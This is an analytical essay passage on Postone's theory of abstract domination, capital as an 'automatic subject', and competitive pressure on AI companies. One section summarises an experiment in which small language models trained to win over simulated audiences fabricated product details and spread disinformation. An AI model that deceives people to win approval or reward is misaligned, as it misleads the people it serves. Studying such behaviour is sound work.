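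States compete as well. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the United States' lead, and that China has called the American companies' plan a "Cold War tactic". One country's legislature can't relieve its firms of this pressure. Two governments that each fear falling behind may constrain each other much as two potteries do, with no one in command. If so, the race would be a case of impersonal domination by something other than capital.

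The cotton industry is a mildly encouraging precedent. In 1855 a British factory inspector found that Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week longer than English ones, yet the English cotton industry still reached its peak in 1860. But Britain had a long head start in machinery, so the precedent may not apply to a country with a small lead.

The last alternative is market power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models can't. Marvel raised the same suspicion about the mill owners. It fits some of Amodei's proposals, such as mandatory risk assessments and audits, but it fits less well with his suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. That rule would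 fall mainly on the few firms that build one frontier model after another, although the leading firm might welcome anything that slows everyone equally.

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The best evidence for competition is that the pledges are conditional. A company that fears being undercut would promise to delay on condition that its rivals are careful too. Ambition or faith in the technology would give it no reason to make that promise. The promise also requires nothing of the company if the condition is never met.

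### Training models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for a similar pressure in a setting where executives' motives can't confound the results. They trained language models to win over an audience and measured how the models' honesty changed. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), in which the ancient god stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

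El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions for each item. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

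With text feedback, the results for deception were as follows. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
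| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, only Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

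El and Zou's headline figures need careful reading because some combine results from different models or training methods. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in win rate from the simpler training method, while the deception figure comes from text feedback. Their election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The most dramatic pair, a 7.5-point gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, does come from a single model trained one way. But some of the large percentage increases start from low baselines. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57% under the simpler method, which is about five more pitches in 1,024.

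El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits. Misleading sales pitches still rose by 18% on average, and populism by 19%. Disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Human participants comparing product descriptions also preferred the trained Llama's version, choosing it in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The experiment didn't cover what happens after a sale, when a real customer can discover that the case is not silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that training on feedback from real users, who can penalise fabrications, might reduce the problem.

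The experiment is limited as evidence for the argument about capital mainly because it contains no firms. No one in it can go bankrupt, and the two versions in each round of training came from the same model. A monopolist who wanted a persuasive model could use the same procedure and would presumably get the same falsehoods. The results are evidence that rewarding whatever wins an audience can produce deception that nobody asked for, but they don't show whether a company that noticed the deception could afford to stop.

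## Postone on labour time as a form of domination

Competition explains why one pottery or one AI company can't easily slow down alone. A law that binds every firm can relieve this pressure, and many socialists hoped to remove it permanently through public ownership and planning. In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), Moishe Postone, a historian at the University of Chicago, read Marx as arguing that labour time itself dominates people in capitalism. On this reading, it could continue to dominate them even after private ownership was abolished.

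### The Marxism he rejected

Postone called the view he opposed "traditional Marxism". In *Rethinking Marx (in a Post-Marxist World)* (2009), a paper he first gave in 1995, he defined it as any analysis, whatever its party or period, that explains capitalism essentially through private property, the market and the class relations that go with them. On this view, a cotton mill is a piece of technology that belongs to the wrong people. If the public took it over and a plan replaced the market, the same mill could serve everyone.

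Twentieth-century history made Postone doubt this. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry, but its people still worked for wages in factories. In the West, governments of left and right expanded the welfare state for about 25 years after the Second World War and began to cut it in the 1970s. In a later lecture, *Rethinking Marx's Critical Theory*, he argued that political decisions can't explain such a uniform pattern, so structural constraints must bind every government. That inference is hasty, because governments also copied one another and all faced the same jump in oil prices.

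### Work as the link between strangers

Postone argues that in non-capitalist societies, overt social ties determine who does which work and who gets the product. A serf gives grain to a lord because he is that lord's serf, and a child eats the family's bread because she belongs to the family. In capitalism, a weaver gets bread because she has worked and been paid, and the baker neither knows nor cares who she is.

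Her weaving therefore turns yarn into cloth, as weaving does anywhere, and also gives her a claim on what strangers make. Postone reserves the term "abstract labour" for the second function, so for him it means something more specific than a quantity of effort. He thinks labour has this function only in capitalism, so he denies that Marx was praising work as the source of all wealth, or that socialism would mean a society of workers who finally had the standing they deserved.

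If people live by exchanging their work, they depend on how much it counts for, and nobody decides that. The average performance of all weavers sets the socially necessary labour time for a yard of cloth, and each weaver has to meet that standard, which her own work helps to set.

*Abstract domination* is this rule by standards that people's own labour creates. In a passage of the 1995 paper that Winn reprints in *Postone on power, structure and agency*, Postone writes that it "has no determinate locus". There is no office from which someone exercises it. The weaver experiences it mostly as her own need for food and rent. It also applies to capitalists, though they are far richer and more powerful than she is.

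### Two kinds of wealth and two kinds of time

*Material wealth* is the quantity and quality of useful things. It depends on knowledge, organisation, soil and weather as well as labour, so a good harvest makes a village richer in this sense even if nobody worked harder. *Value* depends on labour time alone. Postone holds that value is the dominant form of wealth in capitalism and that Marx never thought it was the form of wealth in every society.

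He makes a parallel distinction between concrete and abstract time. People measure concrete time by events. Ike, in *Time*, gives the example of the time it takes to cook rice, and Thompson, in *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism*, describes the "cattle clock" of the Nuer, a people of the upper Nile who told the time of day by their round of herding tasks. Abstract time runs in equal units whatever happens in them, so an hour is the same length whether a weaver produces 20 yards of cloth or waits for yarn.

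Postone traced the uniform working hour to the cloth-making towns of medieval Europe, where employers and workers had reason to argue about exactly how long a day's work lasted. He thought clocks alone did not create abstract time, and pointed out that the Japanese rebuilt European clocks to show hours that changed length with the seasons.

### The treadmill

Postone's main example is of weavers whose output rises from 20 yards of cloth an hour to 40. The table below gives value in minutes of socially necessary labour and includes only the value added by weaving, not that of the yarn or the wear on the loom.

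| | Yards woven in an hour | Value of a yard | Value created in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on old looms | 20 | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| First weaver on a new loom | 40 | 3 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Last weaver on an old loom | 20 | 1½ minutes | 30 minutes |
| Everyone on new looms | 40 | 1½ minutes | 60 minutes |

The first weaver to change looms creates twice as much value in an hour as she did before, because the old looms still set the standard. She loses this advantage once all the others have changed too. An hour of weaving then yields 60 minutes of value again, although it produces twice as much cloth. Postone calls this a treadmill. He and Barbara Brick had already written in 1982 that capitalism "must constantly accumulate to stand still", in a passage Winn quotes in *The treadmill of capitalism*.

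The clock hour stays the same length, but a weaver now has to produce 40 yards for her hour to count as a full one. If someone invents a loom that weaves 80, she will have to produce 80. Postone describes this as a movement *of* time, in contrast to the ordinary movement of events in time.

Nobody has to intend any of this. The first weaver, like Marx's innovator, wants to earn more, and the others have to follow. None of them chose 40 yards as the standard for the trade.

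### From the pace of work to the length of the day

Postone thinks the treadmill also explains why labour-saving machines have saved so little labour. A village that weaves for its own use and wants 160 yards of cloth a day needs 8 hours of work at 20 yards an hour, but only 4 at 40. When output per hour doubles, the villagers can make twice as much cloth or work half as long. He argues that the second option disappears where value is the form of wealth, because 4 hours of weaving create only 4 hours' worth of value, however much cloth they produce.

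This doesn't follow from the treadmill alone, which sets how fast a weaver must work but not how long. Suppose that bakers, shoemakers and everyone else have doubled their output too. A loaf then contains half as much labour as it used to, and 4 hours' worth of cloth buys as many loaves as 8 hours' worth did before. A weaver who owned her loom would have to weave 40 yards an hour, but she could stop at midday and live as well as before.

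To extend his argument from the pace of work to its hours, Postone needs surplus-value, and therefore an employer. Suppose the weaver works an 8-hour day for someone else, and the things she buys with her wage take 4 hours to produce. The other 4 hours are surplus. Now suppose productivity repeatedly doubles in all the trades that supply her.

| Productivity | Hours to produce what she buys | Surplus hours in an 8-hour day | Gain from the last doubling |
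|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | 4 | 4 | |
| 2 times | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 times | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 times | ½ | 7½ | ½ |

After the first doubling, the employer could send her home two hours early and still have the 4 surplus hours he started with. But his aim is to increase the surplus, so he keeps her for the full day.

Each doubling of productivity also adds only half as much surplus-value as the one before. Postone concludes that capital needs faster and faster productivity growth for the same increase in surplus-value, and therefore uses up raw materials at an accelerating rate. He considers this a better explanation of environmental destruction than greed or a general love of growth. A society that wanted more goods, rather than more value, would grow differently.

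The table assumes that the weaver never buys more than she did at the start. If her purchases doubled each time productivity did, they would still take 4 hours to produce and the surplus would not grow. Real wages have risen greatly since Marx's time. Productivity growth has not kept accelerating either, and in most rich countries it was slower in the decades after 1973 than in the decades before.

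### Is it about labour, or only about costs?

A reader who rejects the labour theory of value can give nearly the same account in terms of money, as with Marx's innovator. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2016) explains the historical case this way, through costs and falling cloth prices.

In the money version, an hour's earnings needn't return exactly to their original level. Suppose cloth sells for 30p a yard more than the yarn costs, so that an hour's 20 yards bring in £6. Once everyone weaves 40 yards an hour, the margin might fall to 15p, bringing in £6 again, or only to 17p, bringing in £6.80, because the new looms cost more. Saving time also has no special role, since a mill can undercut its rivals just as well by saving coal.

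Postone would not accept this as a substitute. In the lecture he insists that the treadmill comes from the way labour time measures value, and that competition only spreads the pattern. Competition alone doesn't determine the standard, but the example doesn't work without competition, because the weavers on old looms would have no reason to change and the first weaver could keep her 120 minutes.

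His version also gets much of its neatness from a definition. Bessen's *More/Better Machines* reports that an American weaver in 1902, using seven or eight power looms, produced over 25 times as many yards an hour as a weaver with one handloom in 1802. On Marx's measure, both created the same value per hour, assuming equal skill and intensity. No evidence about the cotton industry could refute this, because Marx defines value by hours of average labour. The claim that firms in effect pursue value in this sense could be false, however. They keep their accounts in money, and Postone offers little evidence that labour time explains their behaviour better than cost does.

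Without the labour theory, the pressure to keep up therefore remains, but the "domination of time" is only a vivid description of workplaces where wages are the main cost.

### Have working hours fallen?

*Time for Things* reports that working hours in Europe and the United States fell by 30 per cent between 1870 and 1930 as productivity rose. The economist John Maynard Keynes expected the trend to continue. This seems to be the release from work that the treadmill is supposed to prevent.

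Postone knew about these reductions. In a 2012 essay that Winn quotes in *Real subsumption*, he mentions the English campaign for a ten-hour day and the later campaigns for eight hours. He claims only that machines have lightened work much less than people might have expected. He adds that since 1973, at least in the United States, the trend has reversed, with many people working longer and harder while others can't find enough work.

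The shortfall is real, but a more ordinary explanation may be that people preferred more goods to more free time. A family could live as its great-grandparents did in 1870 on far fewer hours of work, but hardly anyone wants to. Postone might answer that capitalism shapes these wants, and that few employers offer a two-day week anyway. The second answer is better because we can check what employers offer.

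Differences between countries are harder for Postone to explain. In OECD figures for the early 2020s, the average German worker worked about 1,340 hours a year and the average American about 1,800. Part-time work accounts for some of the gap. But both countries are capitalist and have fairly similar output per hour, so the treadmill effect should be about equally strong in both. Unions, holiday laws and taxes more likely explain the difference. Postone's theory may still explain why neither country has a ten-hour week, but it allows politics a large influence on working hours, perhaps larger than he thought.

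### The same mill under new owners

Marx distinguished two stages in capital's control of work. In the first, *formal subsumption*, a merchant might supply yarn to cottage weavers and collect the cloth. He profits from their work, but they weave much as they always have. In the second, *real subsumption*, the owner reorganises the work itself. He might put power looms in a mill and divide the job into small repeated tasks, so that each yard of cloth takes less time to make.

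By the second stage, Postone argues, production has become "intrinsically capitalist". The pursuit of surplus-value has shaped the machines and the jobs, so a public authority that took over the mill would also take over its monotonous work. He therefore thinks ending capitalism requires changing how people produce as well as who owns the factory.

If the new owners sell their cloth, they still have to match the 40 yards an hour of other mills. This is a serious problem for a workers' co-operative, but it comes from the market. The design of the mill could cause problems too, though Postone's case for this is less secure, because the new owners could run the same looms for half the day or let people swap jobs. The work may also need more skill than he suggests. He wrote that production comes to depend more on general knowledge and less on craft skill, yet Bessen found that much of the labour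 saved in weaving came from what weavers themselves learned.

The Soviet Union ought to be the best test of Postone's argument, since it removed private owners. Postone suggested that it was an alternative and failed form of capital accumulation. *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* (2007), a review in the Brighton libertarian Marxist magazine *Aufheben*, complains that he never examined the country in detail. It draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that the class relation survived because Soviet workers still owned nothing and took orders from bureaucrats, and that production went badly because planners had kept market-style factories without the market.

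Soviet history contains something like a treadmill. After Alexei Stakhanov and other workers set celebrated production records in 1935, the government raised output norms across industry the next year, and ordinary workers had to produce more for the same pay. This supports Postone to the extent that it happened without private owners. But workers who resented the new norms could name the officials responsible, so this is a poor example of domination with "no determinate locus".

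### Why he thought freedom was possible

Postone thought that capitalism itself creates the means of leaving it, and he did not think people could escape by going back to handlooms. The pursuit of productivity draws science into production, and the output of goods comes to depend more on society's overall knowledge and less on the hours people work. Long hours of repetitive work become less and less necessary for producing useful things but remain necessary for producing value.

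Postone measures this gap by "superfluous labor time", in a passage of his 1993 book that Angry Bear's *Three "Fragment[s] on Machines"* quotes. It is the difference between the labour time that capital requires and the amount that people would need if material wealth were what counted. In the weaving village it would be 4 hours a day, provided the villagers still wanted only 160 yards. Nobody can calculate the figure for a whole society without first deciding what people would want.

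The gap also explains how people living under capitalism can criticise it, which Postone thought a good theory must explain. They can compare the work they do with the work that would be necessary, without needing an outside standpoint or a memory of better times. If they acted on the comparison, he wrote in a passage that Autonomies (2018) reprints, people could for the first time "become the subjects of their own social practices", a position he thought capital now occupies.

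Postone did not claim that this will happen. According to the *Aufheben* review, he even held that it could not have happened in the age of manual workshops, before machine industry. Wealth then depended so heavily on direct labour that capital's rule would have survived the abolition of private property. The reviewers are unimpressed by the possibility he sees in modern industry. They compare capitalism as he describes it to a planet that one force pulls towards the sun and another pulls away, so that it orbits for ever. Such a contradiction can last indefinitely, and Postone says very little about who would end it or how.

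### Does he leave out class?

The *Aufheben* reviewers' more basic complaint is that Postone built his theory from the first chapter of *Capital*, where Marx imagines independent producers exchanging their goods, and then applied it to a society in which most people have no goods to sell. A mill worker doesn't exchange cloth for bread, because the cloth belongs to her employer. She works because she owns neither a loom nor anything else she could live on, while her employer needn't work at all. In Postone's theory, labour time dominates "people", and the philosopher Chris Arthur, whom the reviewers quote, asked, "Which people? Industrialists? Bureaucrats? Bishops?" The theory doesn't distinguish the compulsion on a wage worker from the compulsion on a top manager or a shopkeeper.

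The weaving example supports them on one important point. A weaver who owned her loom could take free afternoons when her productivity rose, but a weaver without one could not, because her employer decided her hours. Postone's explanation of why people go on working long days therefore depends heavily on property, although he treats it as secondary.

Class also affects who gains. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) reports that conditions in Manchester, a centre of the new cotton technology, were appalling in the 1830s and that prosperity was more widely shared only later, probably after about 1850. Textile machinery was improving in both periods, so the treadmill can't explain the change by itself.

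In passages the reviewers quote at length, Postone answered that class conflict is a "driving element" of capitalism's development, but only because commodities and capital already structure the society in which it takes place. Workers fight over wages and hours because they sell their labour-power for wages by the hour. Workers' Liberty, a British socialist group, quotes passages in which he credited workers' struggles with helping to democratise and humanise capitalism, but did not expect a workers' victory to bring about socialism. Marcel Stoetzler defends him by pointing out that he says only that class can't *fully* explain capitalism, but Arthur replies that Postone keeps shifting from "not fully" to "not at all".

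Stoetzler is right about what Postone wrote, but the reviewers have found a weakness in Postone's theory. They compare class struggle in his account to a battery in an electric circuit, which drives the current only along wires already laid. When English workers won shorter hours, employers turned to faster machines, and Postone can describe the workers' victory as a step in capital's development. He could describe almost any strike, won or lost, in the same way, so his theory will not help anyone predict which strikes will change something.

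When asked about class, Postone said that the forms of domination "dominate the bourgeoisie as well", though the bourgeoisie "benefit enormously from them" (Workers' Liberty, *work time and working class*, 2017). He added that earlier ruling classes were not dominated and could basically do what they wanted until somebody stopped them. This overstates the contrast, because a medieval duke who neglected his castles and soldiers could lose his lands to a neighbour who did not, much as a mill owner with old looms loses his customers.

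The two sides are closer on whether owners are free, though, than the tone of the review suggests. *Aufheben* accepts that a capitalist must "give up his will to alien powers, to capital and its laws", but points out that he grows rich by doing so while his workers don't. The reply to the demystifying objection needs only the part *Aufheben* accepts, that owning a process doesn't guarantee that you can direct it.

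## Whether capital is a subject or only looks like one

Some of Marx's readers argue that if capital's laws bind owners as well as workers, then capital itself is in charge, and they take "automatic subject" as an exact description. Others think this reading repeats the illusion Marx set out to explain. The dispute matters for the reply to the demystifying objection, because a critic who thinks the fear of AI is superstitious won't be persuaded by a theory of the economy that has the same fault.

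### Postone's use of Hegel

Hegel described history as the work of *Geist*, or spirit. Spirit expresses itself in outward things such as laws, states and religions, fails at first to recognise them as its own, and finally takes them back. In 1923 the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács gave this role to the working class. He argued that workers produce the social world through their labour and would take possession of it by overthrowing capitalism.

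Postone (2003), in *Lukács and the Dialectical Critique of Capitalism*, argues that Lukács identified the wrong thing as the subject. His evidence is a change in Marx's vocabulary. In *The Holy Family* (1845) Marx criticised Hegel for turning "substance" into a "subject". In *Capital* he wrote that the substance of value is abstract labour, and he called value in motion both a subject and a "self-moving substance". Postone thinks Marx had concluded that Hegel's description was true only of capitalism, not of history in general.

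Capital is an odd subject even on this account. Unlike Hegel's spirit, which is at work in all of history and comes to know itself, capital belongs to one period and is, in Postone's word, "blind". It has no consciousness and is not identical with any class or group of people. Postone uses "Subject" for a set of social relations that people maintain through their activity but that develop independently of what any of them want.

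The goal of politics depends on whether the working class or capital is the subject of history. If it is the working class, socialism means that this class realises itself and society is openly organised around labour. If it is capital, people become free only by abolishing capital. Postone adds that those who celebrate a logic of history, whichever class they expect to benefit, are celebrating a symptom of unfreedom.

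The parallel with Hegel is good evidence of what Marx had in mind but much weaker evidence about capitalism, because a description can closely match a philosopher's concept without the concept explaining anything. Postone's better argument is that capitalism has a built-in direction, which he illustrates with the treadmill, and that other societies have none. The claim about other societies is doubtful, because rivalry between medieval dukes would have given feudal society a direction too, towards larger armies.

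### Could it be the only subject?

Robert Kurz and Anselm Jappe, from a German school of Marxism called value criticism, go further than Postone. Ludenhoff, in *Marx, capitalism and the 'automatic subject'*, quotes Jappe's claim that "in capitalism there can be only one subject: the automatic subject". On this view, workers and owners do act, but the economy has already set their aims. When a spinner strikes for 4 shillings a day instead of 3, she acts as a seller of labour-power and takes the existence of wages and prices for granted. Jappe therefore treats classes and their conflicts as consequences of the logic of value.

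Kurz titled a 1993 essay *Subjektlose Herrschaft* ("domination without a subject"), so even he did not picture capital as a kind of person.

Jappe's claim depends on what a subject must do, and it is hard to find a meaning of the word that includes capital and excludes everyone else. Perhaps a subject must shape society as a whole, which the spinner doesn't do. But if the shaping must be deliberate, capital is not a subject either. If unintended effects also count, the workers whose campaigns helped bring in the Factory Acts shaped English industry a good deal, whether or not they had wages in mind.

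### A subject that has to get people to work

Chris Arthur, who questioned Postone about which people labour time dominates, thinks capital is a subject with a permanent difficulty. He reads it as a form that determines itself, since value in the circuit has no aim except more value. He compares this with Hegel's *Logic*, in which each concept develops out of the one before. Lange (2016) points out how broad this comparison is, since it matches the basic structure of *Capital* to the whole of Hegel's book.

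But capital, as a form, can't do any work itself. It depends on workers who have purposes of their own, and *Value, Labour and Negativity* (Arthur 2001) describes capital's takeover of their powers as "essentially contested". When an employer buys 12 hours of a spinner's time, the purchase doesn't settle how much spinning the spinner will do.

Bellofiore (2013), in *Il Capitale come feticcio automatico e come soggetto, e la sua costituzione*, finds two lines of argument in the first five chapters of *Capital*. The first describes a circular process, in which the result of each round is the start of the next and capital looks like a subject that produces itself. The second describes a linear process, from the workers' labour to the new value, which can break down. Bellofiore (2016), in *Marx after Hegel*, calls the workplace a "contested terrain" for this reason. The employer owns the spinner's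 labour because he has paid for it, but her capacity to work stays attached to her, and he can use it only by using her body and mind.

In Marx's example of the spinner, the employer lays out 27 shillings and gets yarn worth 30. If the spinner and her colleagues worked at half speed, their 12 hours would count as 6, they would use half as much cotton, and the surplus of 3 shillings would vanish. Bellofiore adds that firms usually borrow before they produce. A bank that finances the mill is therefore betting on both the spinners' behaviour and the price of yarn, and capital completes its circuit only if both bets succeed.

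This seems a better account than Jappe's because it explains both why capital looks self-sufficient and where it isn't. It depends on the labour theory of value only in Bellofiore's claim that living labour alone creates value.

In his 2024 survey of the concept, Micaloni says that recent writers widely share the analogy between capital and a subject but have not fully applied it to production. He applies it to Marx's chapter on large-scale industry, which he reads as describing how capital gradually takes the role of subject away from workers. For example, a woman spinning at home decides how fast to turn the wheel and when to stop, but in a mill she has to keep pace with the engine.

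The self-acting mule, a spinning machine that spread from the 1830s, is a good test of this reading. Marx quotes Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for factories, who praised the machine as a means of restoring order among the workers. Owners hoped it would end their dependence on skilled spinners. The economic historian William Lazonick found in 1979 that it largely failed to do so in Lancashire, where the men who minded the new machines kept their authority over their assistants and built strong unions. Owners attempted what Micaloni describes, but workers could delay it for decades.

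Rebecca Carson looks for a middle position in Animate Assembly's *Capital*. She says capital has a "quasi-subjectivity" built entirely out of human action, and compares it to an animated film, in which still drawings appear to move. Viewers still see movement even when they know how animation works. The comparison explains why the appearance persists, but not how capital can ruin people who refuse to take part in it.

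### The case for putting people back

Bonefeld (1995), in *Capital as subject and the existence of labor*, objects to calling capital a subject, as the political theorist Bob Jessop had done. Bonefeld argues that Jessop takes capital's existence for granted and asks how it produces, when he should ask how people produce capital. Otherwise the explanation is circular. If someone asks why mills run for 12 hours, the answer is that capital has to grow. If she then asks why it has to grow, the only answer left is that growing is what capital does.

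Bonefeld starts from Max Horkheimer's sentence that human beings produce by their own labour "a reality which increasingly enslaves them". He insists on both the producing and the enslavement, so he doesn't conclude that people are in control. He is as critical of Marxists who imagine workers as free creators outside capital as he is of Postone's side, since workers help to reproduce capital every day. He therefore disagrees with Postone's side about how to explain capital's power, but both accept that people's own products can rule them, and the reply to the demystifying objection needs only that claim.

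Hudis (2005), in *The Death of the Death of the Subject*, argues against Postone that the passages about value as a subject describe only buying and selling, and that Marx dropped the phrase once he turned to production, where capital's dependence on workers becomes visible. He also thinks Marx himself removed the word "subject" from the French edition, under the influence of the Paris Commune of 1871, though the loss of Roy's manuscript makes that hard to confirm.

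The point about production is only partly right, because Marx kept the idea even if he gave up the phrase. In manuscripts of 1863, quoted in an editor's note to Bonefeld's essay, he was writing about production when he said that past labour becomes the sovereign of living labour and "the relation of subject and object is inverted".

Hudis is more successful against Postone's reasons for demoting the working class. Postone argues that anyone who makes workers the subject of history must want to see their present kind of labour fulfilled. But a weaver can fight for shorter hours because she hates weaving. Hudis's counterexample is Raya Dunayevskaya, an American Marxist who in 1958 condemned labour under capitalism and called the Soviet Union state-capitalist, while still treating workers as the people who would change things.

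Hudis and Ludenhoff both worry that if capital is the subject, nobody is left to do anything about it. Ludenhoff thinks Jappe can only wait for rising productivity to break the system down, which would make trying to change people's minds unnecessary. Sympathetic readers see a gap here too. Nesbitt, in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject*, regards the place of class struggle as perhaps the most urgent question Postone left, and Jay, in *After Marxism*, objects that the conditions for change don't explain what would bring it about.

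A theory can be discouraging and still true, so this worry doesn't refute it by itself. A theory that says people can't alter the process at all is wrong, however, because the Factory Acts did alter it. Postone doesn't say that, but Jappe comes close, at least as Ludenhoff presents him.

### Elster's objection

All of these writers are Marxists or sympathetic to Marx, and they argue mostly about how to read him. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected instead to their form of explanation. In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985) he argued that every social fact must in principle be explained by the aims, beliefs and actions of individuals. He complained that Marxists too often treat the fact that something benefits capital as an explanation of it.

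One of his examples comes from the third volume of *Capital*. Marx observed that lenders give credit to able men without money of their own, and that this strengthens the rule of capital by recruiting talent from the classes below. Even if Marx was right about the effect, the lenders made the loans because they expected interest. Anyone who says that the practice exists *because* it strengthens capital has to show how that effect leads lenders to keep lending. Without that link, the explanation fits whatever happens. If lenders turned poor men away, a writer could say that capital needs to keep workers in their place.

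The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended such explanations, answered that people can have good evidence for one before they know how it works. Naturalists could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, long before Darwin explained how this came about. But naturalists had thousands of species to compare, while claims about capitalism as a whole rest on very few cases, so Elster's demand for a mechanism is reasonable here.

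### Selection among firms

Competition drives firms out of business if they fail to match their rivals' productivity, as Nesbitt notes in summarising Postone. The survivors will therefore mostly be firms that did what profit required, whether or not their owners intended it. The economist Armen Alchian made this argument in 1950 with a story about travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an observer some way out of town will find travellers on that road alone, and might suppose that they had planned their trip well.

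The same thing can happen even when no firm fails. Suppose ten merchants each start with £100 and earn 10 per cent a round. Five reinvest everything and five spend their profits.

| | Capital of the five who reinvest | Capital of the five who spend | Reinvestors' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £500 | £500 | 50% |
| After 10 rounds | £1,297 | £500 | 72% |
| After 30 rounds | £8,725 | £500 | 95% |

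The total grows by 5 per cent in the first round and by about 9.5 per cent in the thirty-first, although none of the ten has changed his habits. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that capital had become more determined to grow.

Lenders speed this up. Bellofiore gives banks the job of screening and selecting firms, so a merchant known for his dinners may never get the loan that would let him compete. The lender is a particular person deciding, for an ordinary reason, who gets to expand, which is the kind of link Elster asked for. Elster took the form of the selection argument seriously, but he doubted that selection works fast enough when market conditions keep changing. His doubt is fair for fine adjustments, but it has less force against a large and lasting difference, such as that between a power loom and a handloom.

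Selection therefore offers a defensible version of the claim that firms will on the whole act as capital's growth requires, whatever their owners are like, but it doesn't justify explaining events by what capital *as a whole* needs. Marx lapsed into that kind of explanation when he wrote that the limits on factory labour came from the same necessity that spread guano over exhausted English fields. Employers as a class may well have needed a healthy next generation of workers. But selection among potteries worked against limiting labour, and people in Parliament had to impose the limits that supposedly served capital.

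Selection would favour whatever is good for capital in general only if whole economies competed and failed as firms do. Countries compete, but there are few of them, they copy one another, and they rarely disappear.

The mechanism also depends on conditions that the table leaves out. A merchant who reinvests his profits may have a son who spends them, so selection needs habits that outlast the people who have them. A company with shareholders and a board preserves the habit of reinvesting better than a family does. Courts must also enforce debts and let insolvent firms close. Bonefeld's reminder is useful here, because judges and bailiffs are people, and legislators can change the rules they apply. After the Factory Acts, for example, the textile mills that survived were those that could make a profit with shorter hours.

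### Testing capital as a group agent

None of this yet makes capital an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent needs representations (states that depict how things are), goals (states that specify how things should be), and the ability to act on its goals in light of its representations. They don't require consciousness, and their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. So saying that capital has no mind is not enough to rule it out as an agent.

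List and Pettit argue that some groups of people pass. They start from a problem with voting, which a mill with three directors can illustrate. The directors agree that the mill should buy new looms if and only if demand will rise and the mill can afford them.

| | Will demand rise? | Can the mill afford the looms? | Should it buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
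| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the company counted votes on every question, it would accept both reasons for buying the looms and then refuse to buy them. To act coherently it needs a procedure, such as voting on only the first two questions and drawing the conclusion from the results. The company then buys the looms, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take results like this as grounds for treating the company's judgement as its own, even though people carry out every part of the procedure.

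A market economy has nothing comparable. Prices are the best candidates for its representations. Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that when tin becomes scarce, its price leads thousands of users to use less of it without knowing what caused the shortage. But the market has no procedure for comparing these signals and correcting them when they conflict, as the directors can. It also has no single goal. The weaver's employer wants yarn to be cheap while the spinner's employer wants it to be expensive, and neither cares whether capital in general grows.

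Slumps are stronger evidence that capital only looks like a subject. When sales fall, each firm protects itself by cutting wages and investment, which reduces the sales of other firms. Between 1929 and 1933, output in the United States fell by more than a quarter, although almost every owner would have preferred to expand. An agent with the goal of growth and the power to act on it would have invested. The later recovery doesn't show that capital had such a goal, even if it resembles the robot that rights its cylinders, because a river also gets round a boulder without any representation of the sea.

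So a company may be an agent, but a market economy probably is not. This is a problem for the view that capital is the only subject in capitalist society, because the case for calling firms subjects is stronger than the case for calling capital one.

### How much the argument needs

Most of this debate doesn't affect the reply to the demystifying objection, which requires only that capital be a process that people carry out, that has a stable direction, and that replaces those who resist it. Being replaced can mean going bankrupt, as when a pottery can't match its rivals' costs, or only coming to matter less, as happened to the merchants whose share fell from half to a twentieth. Selection among firms makes this claim about capital plausible without Hegel or the labour theory of value. The claim leaves open whether people acting together could change the direction.

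Whether capital is a subject depends partly on how the word is defined. Capital has some claim to being one in Hegel's sense, because it keeps going by using up other things and recreates the conditions it needs to continue. Each round ends with an employer who has 30 shillings and a spinner who has spent her 3 shillings and must come back to work in the morning, which is what the next round requires.

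In ordinary English, calling capital a "subject" does more harm than good, because the word suggests something that could weigh its options or change its mind, and capital can't. Languages also change in a steady direction that nobody chose, and Jay mentions language as a system that no one consciously constructed, yet hardly anyone would say that English decided to drop its case endings. Postone, who uses "subject" most carefully, has to add straight away that his Subject is blind and knows nothing, a correction that the word "process" wouldn't need.

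## Whether people can be dominated when no one dominates them

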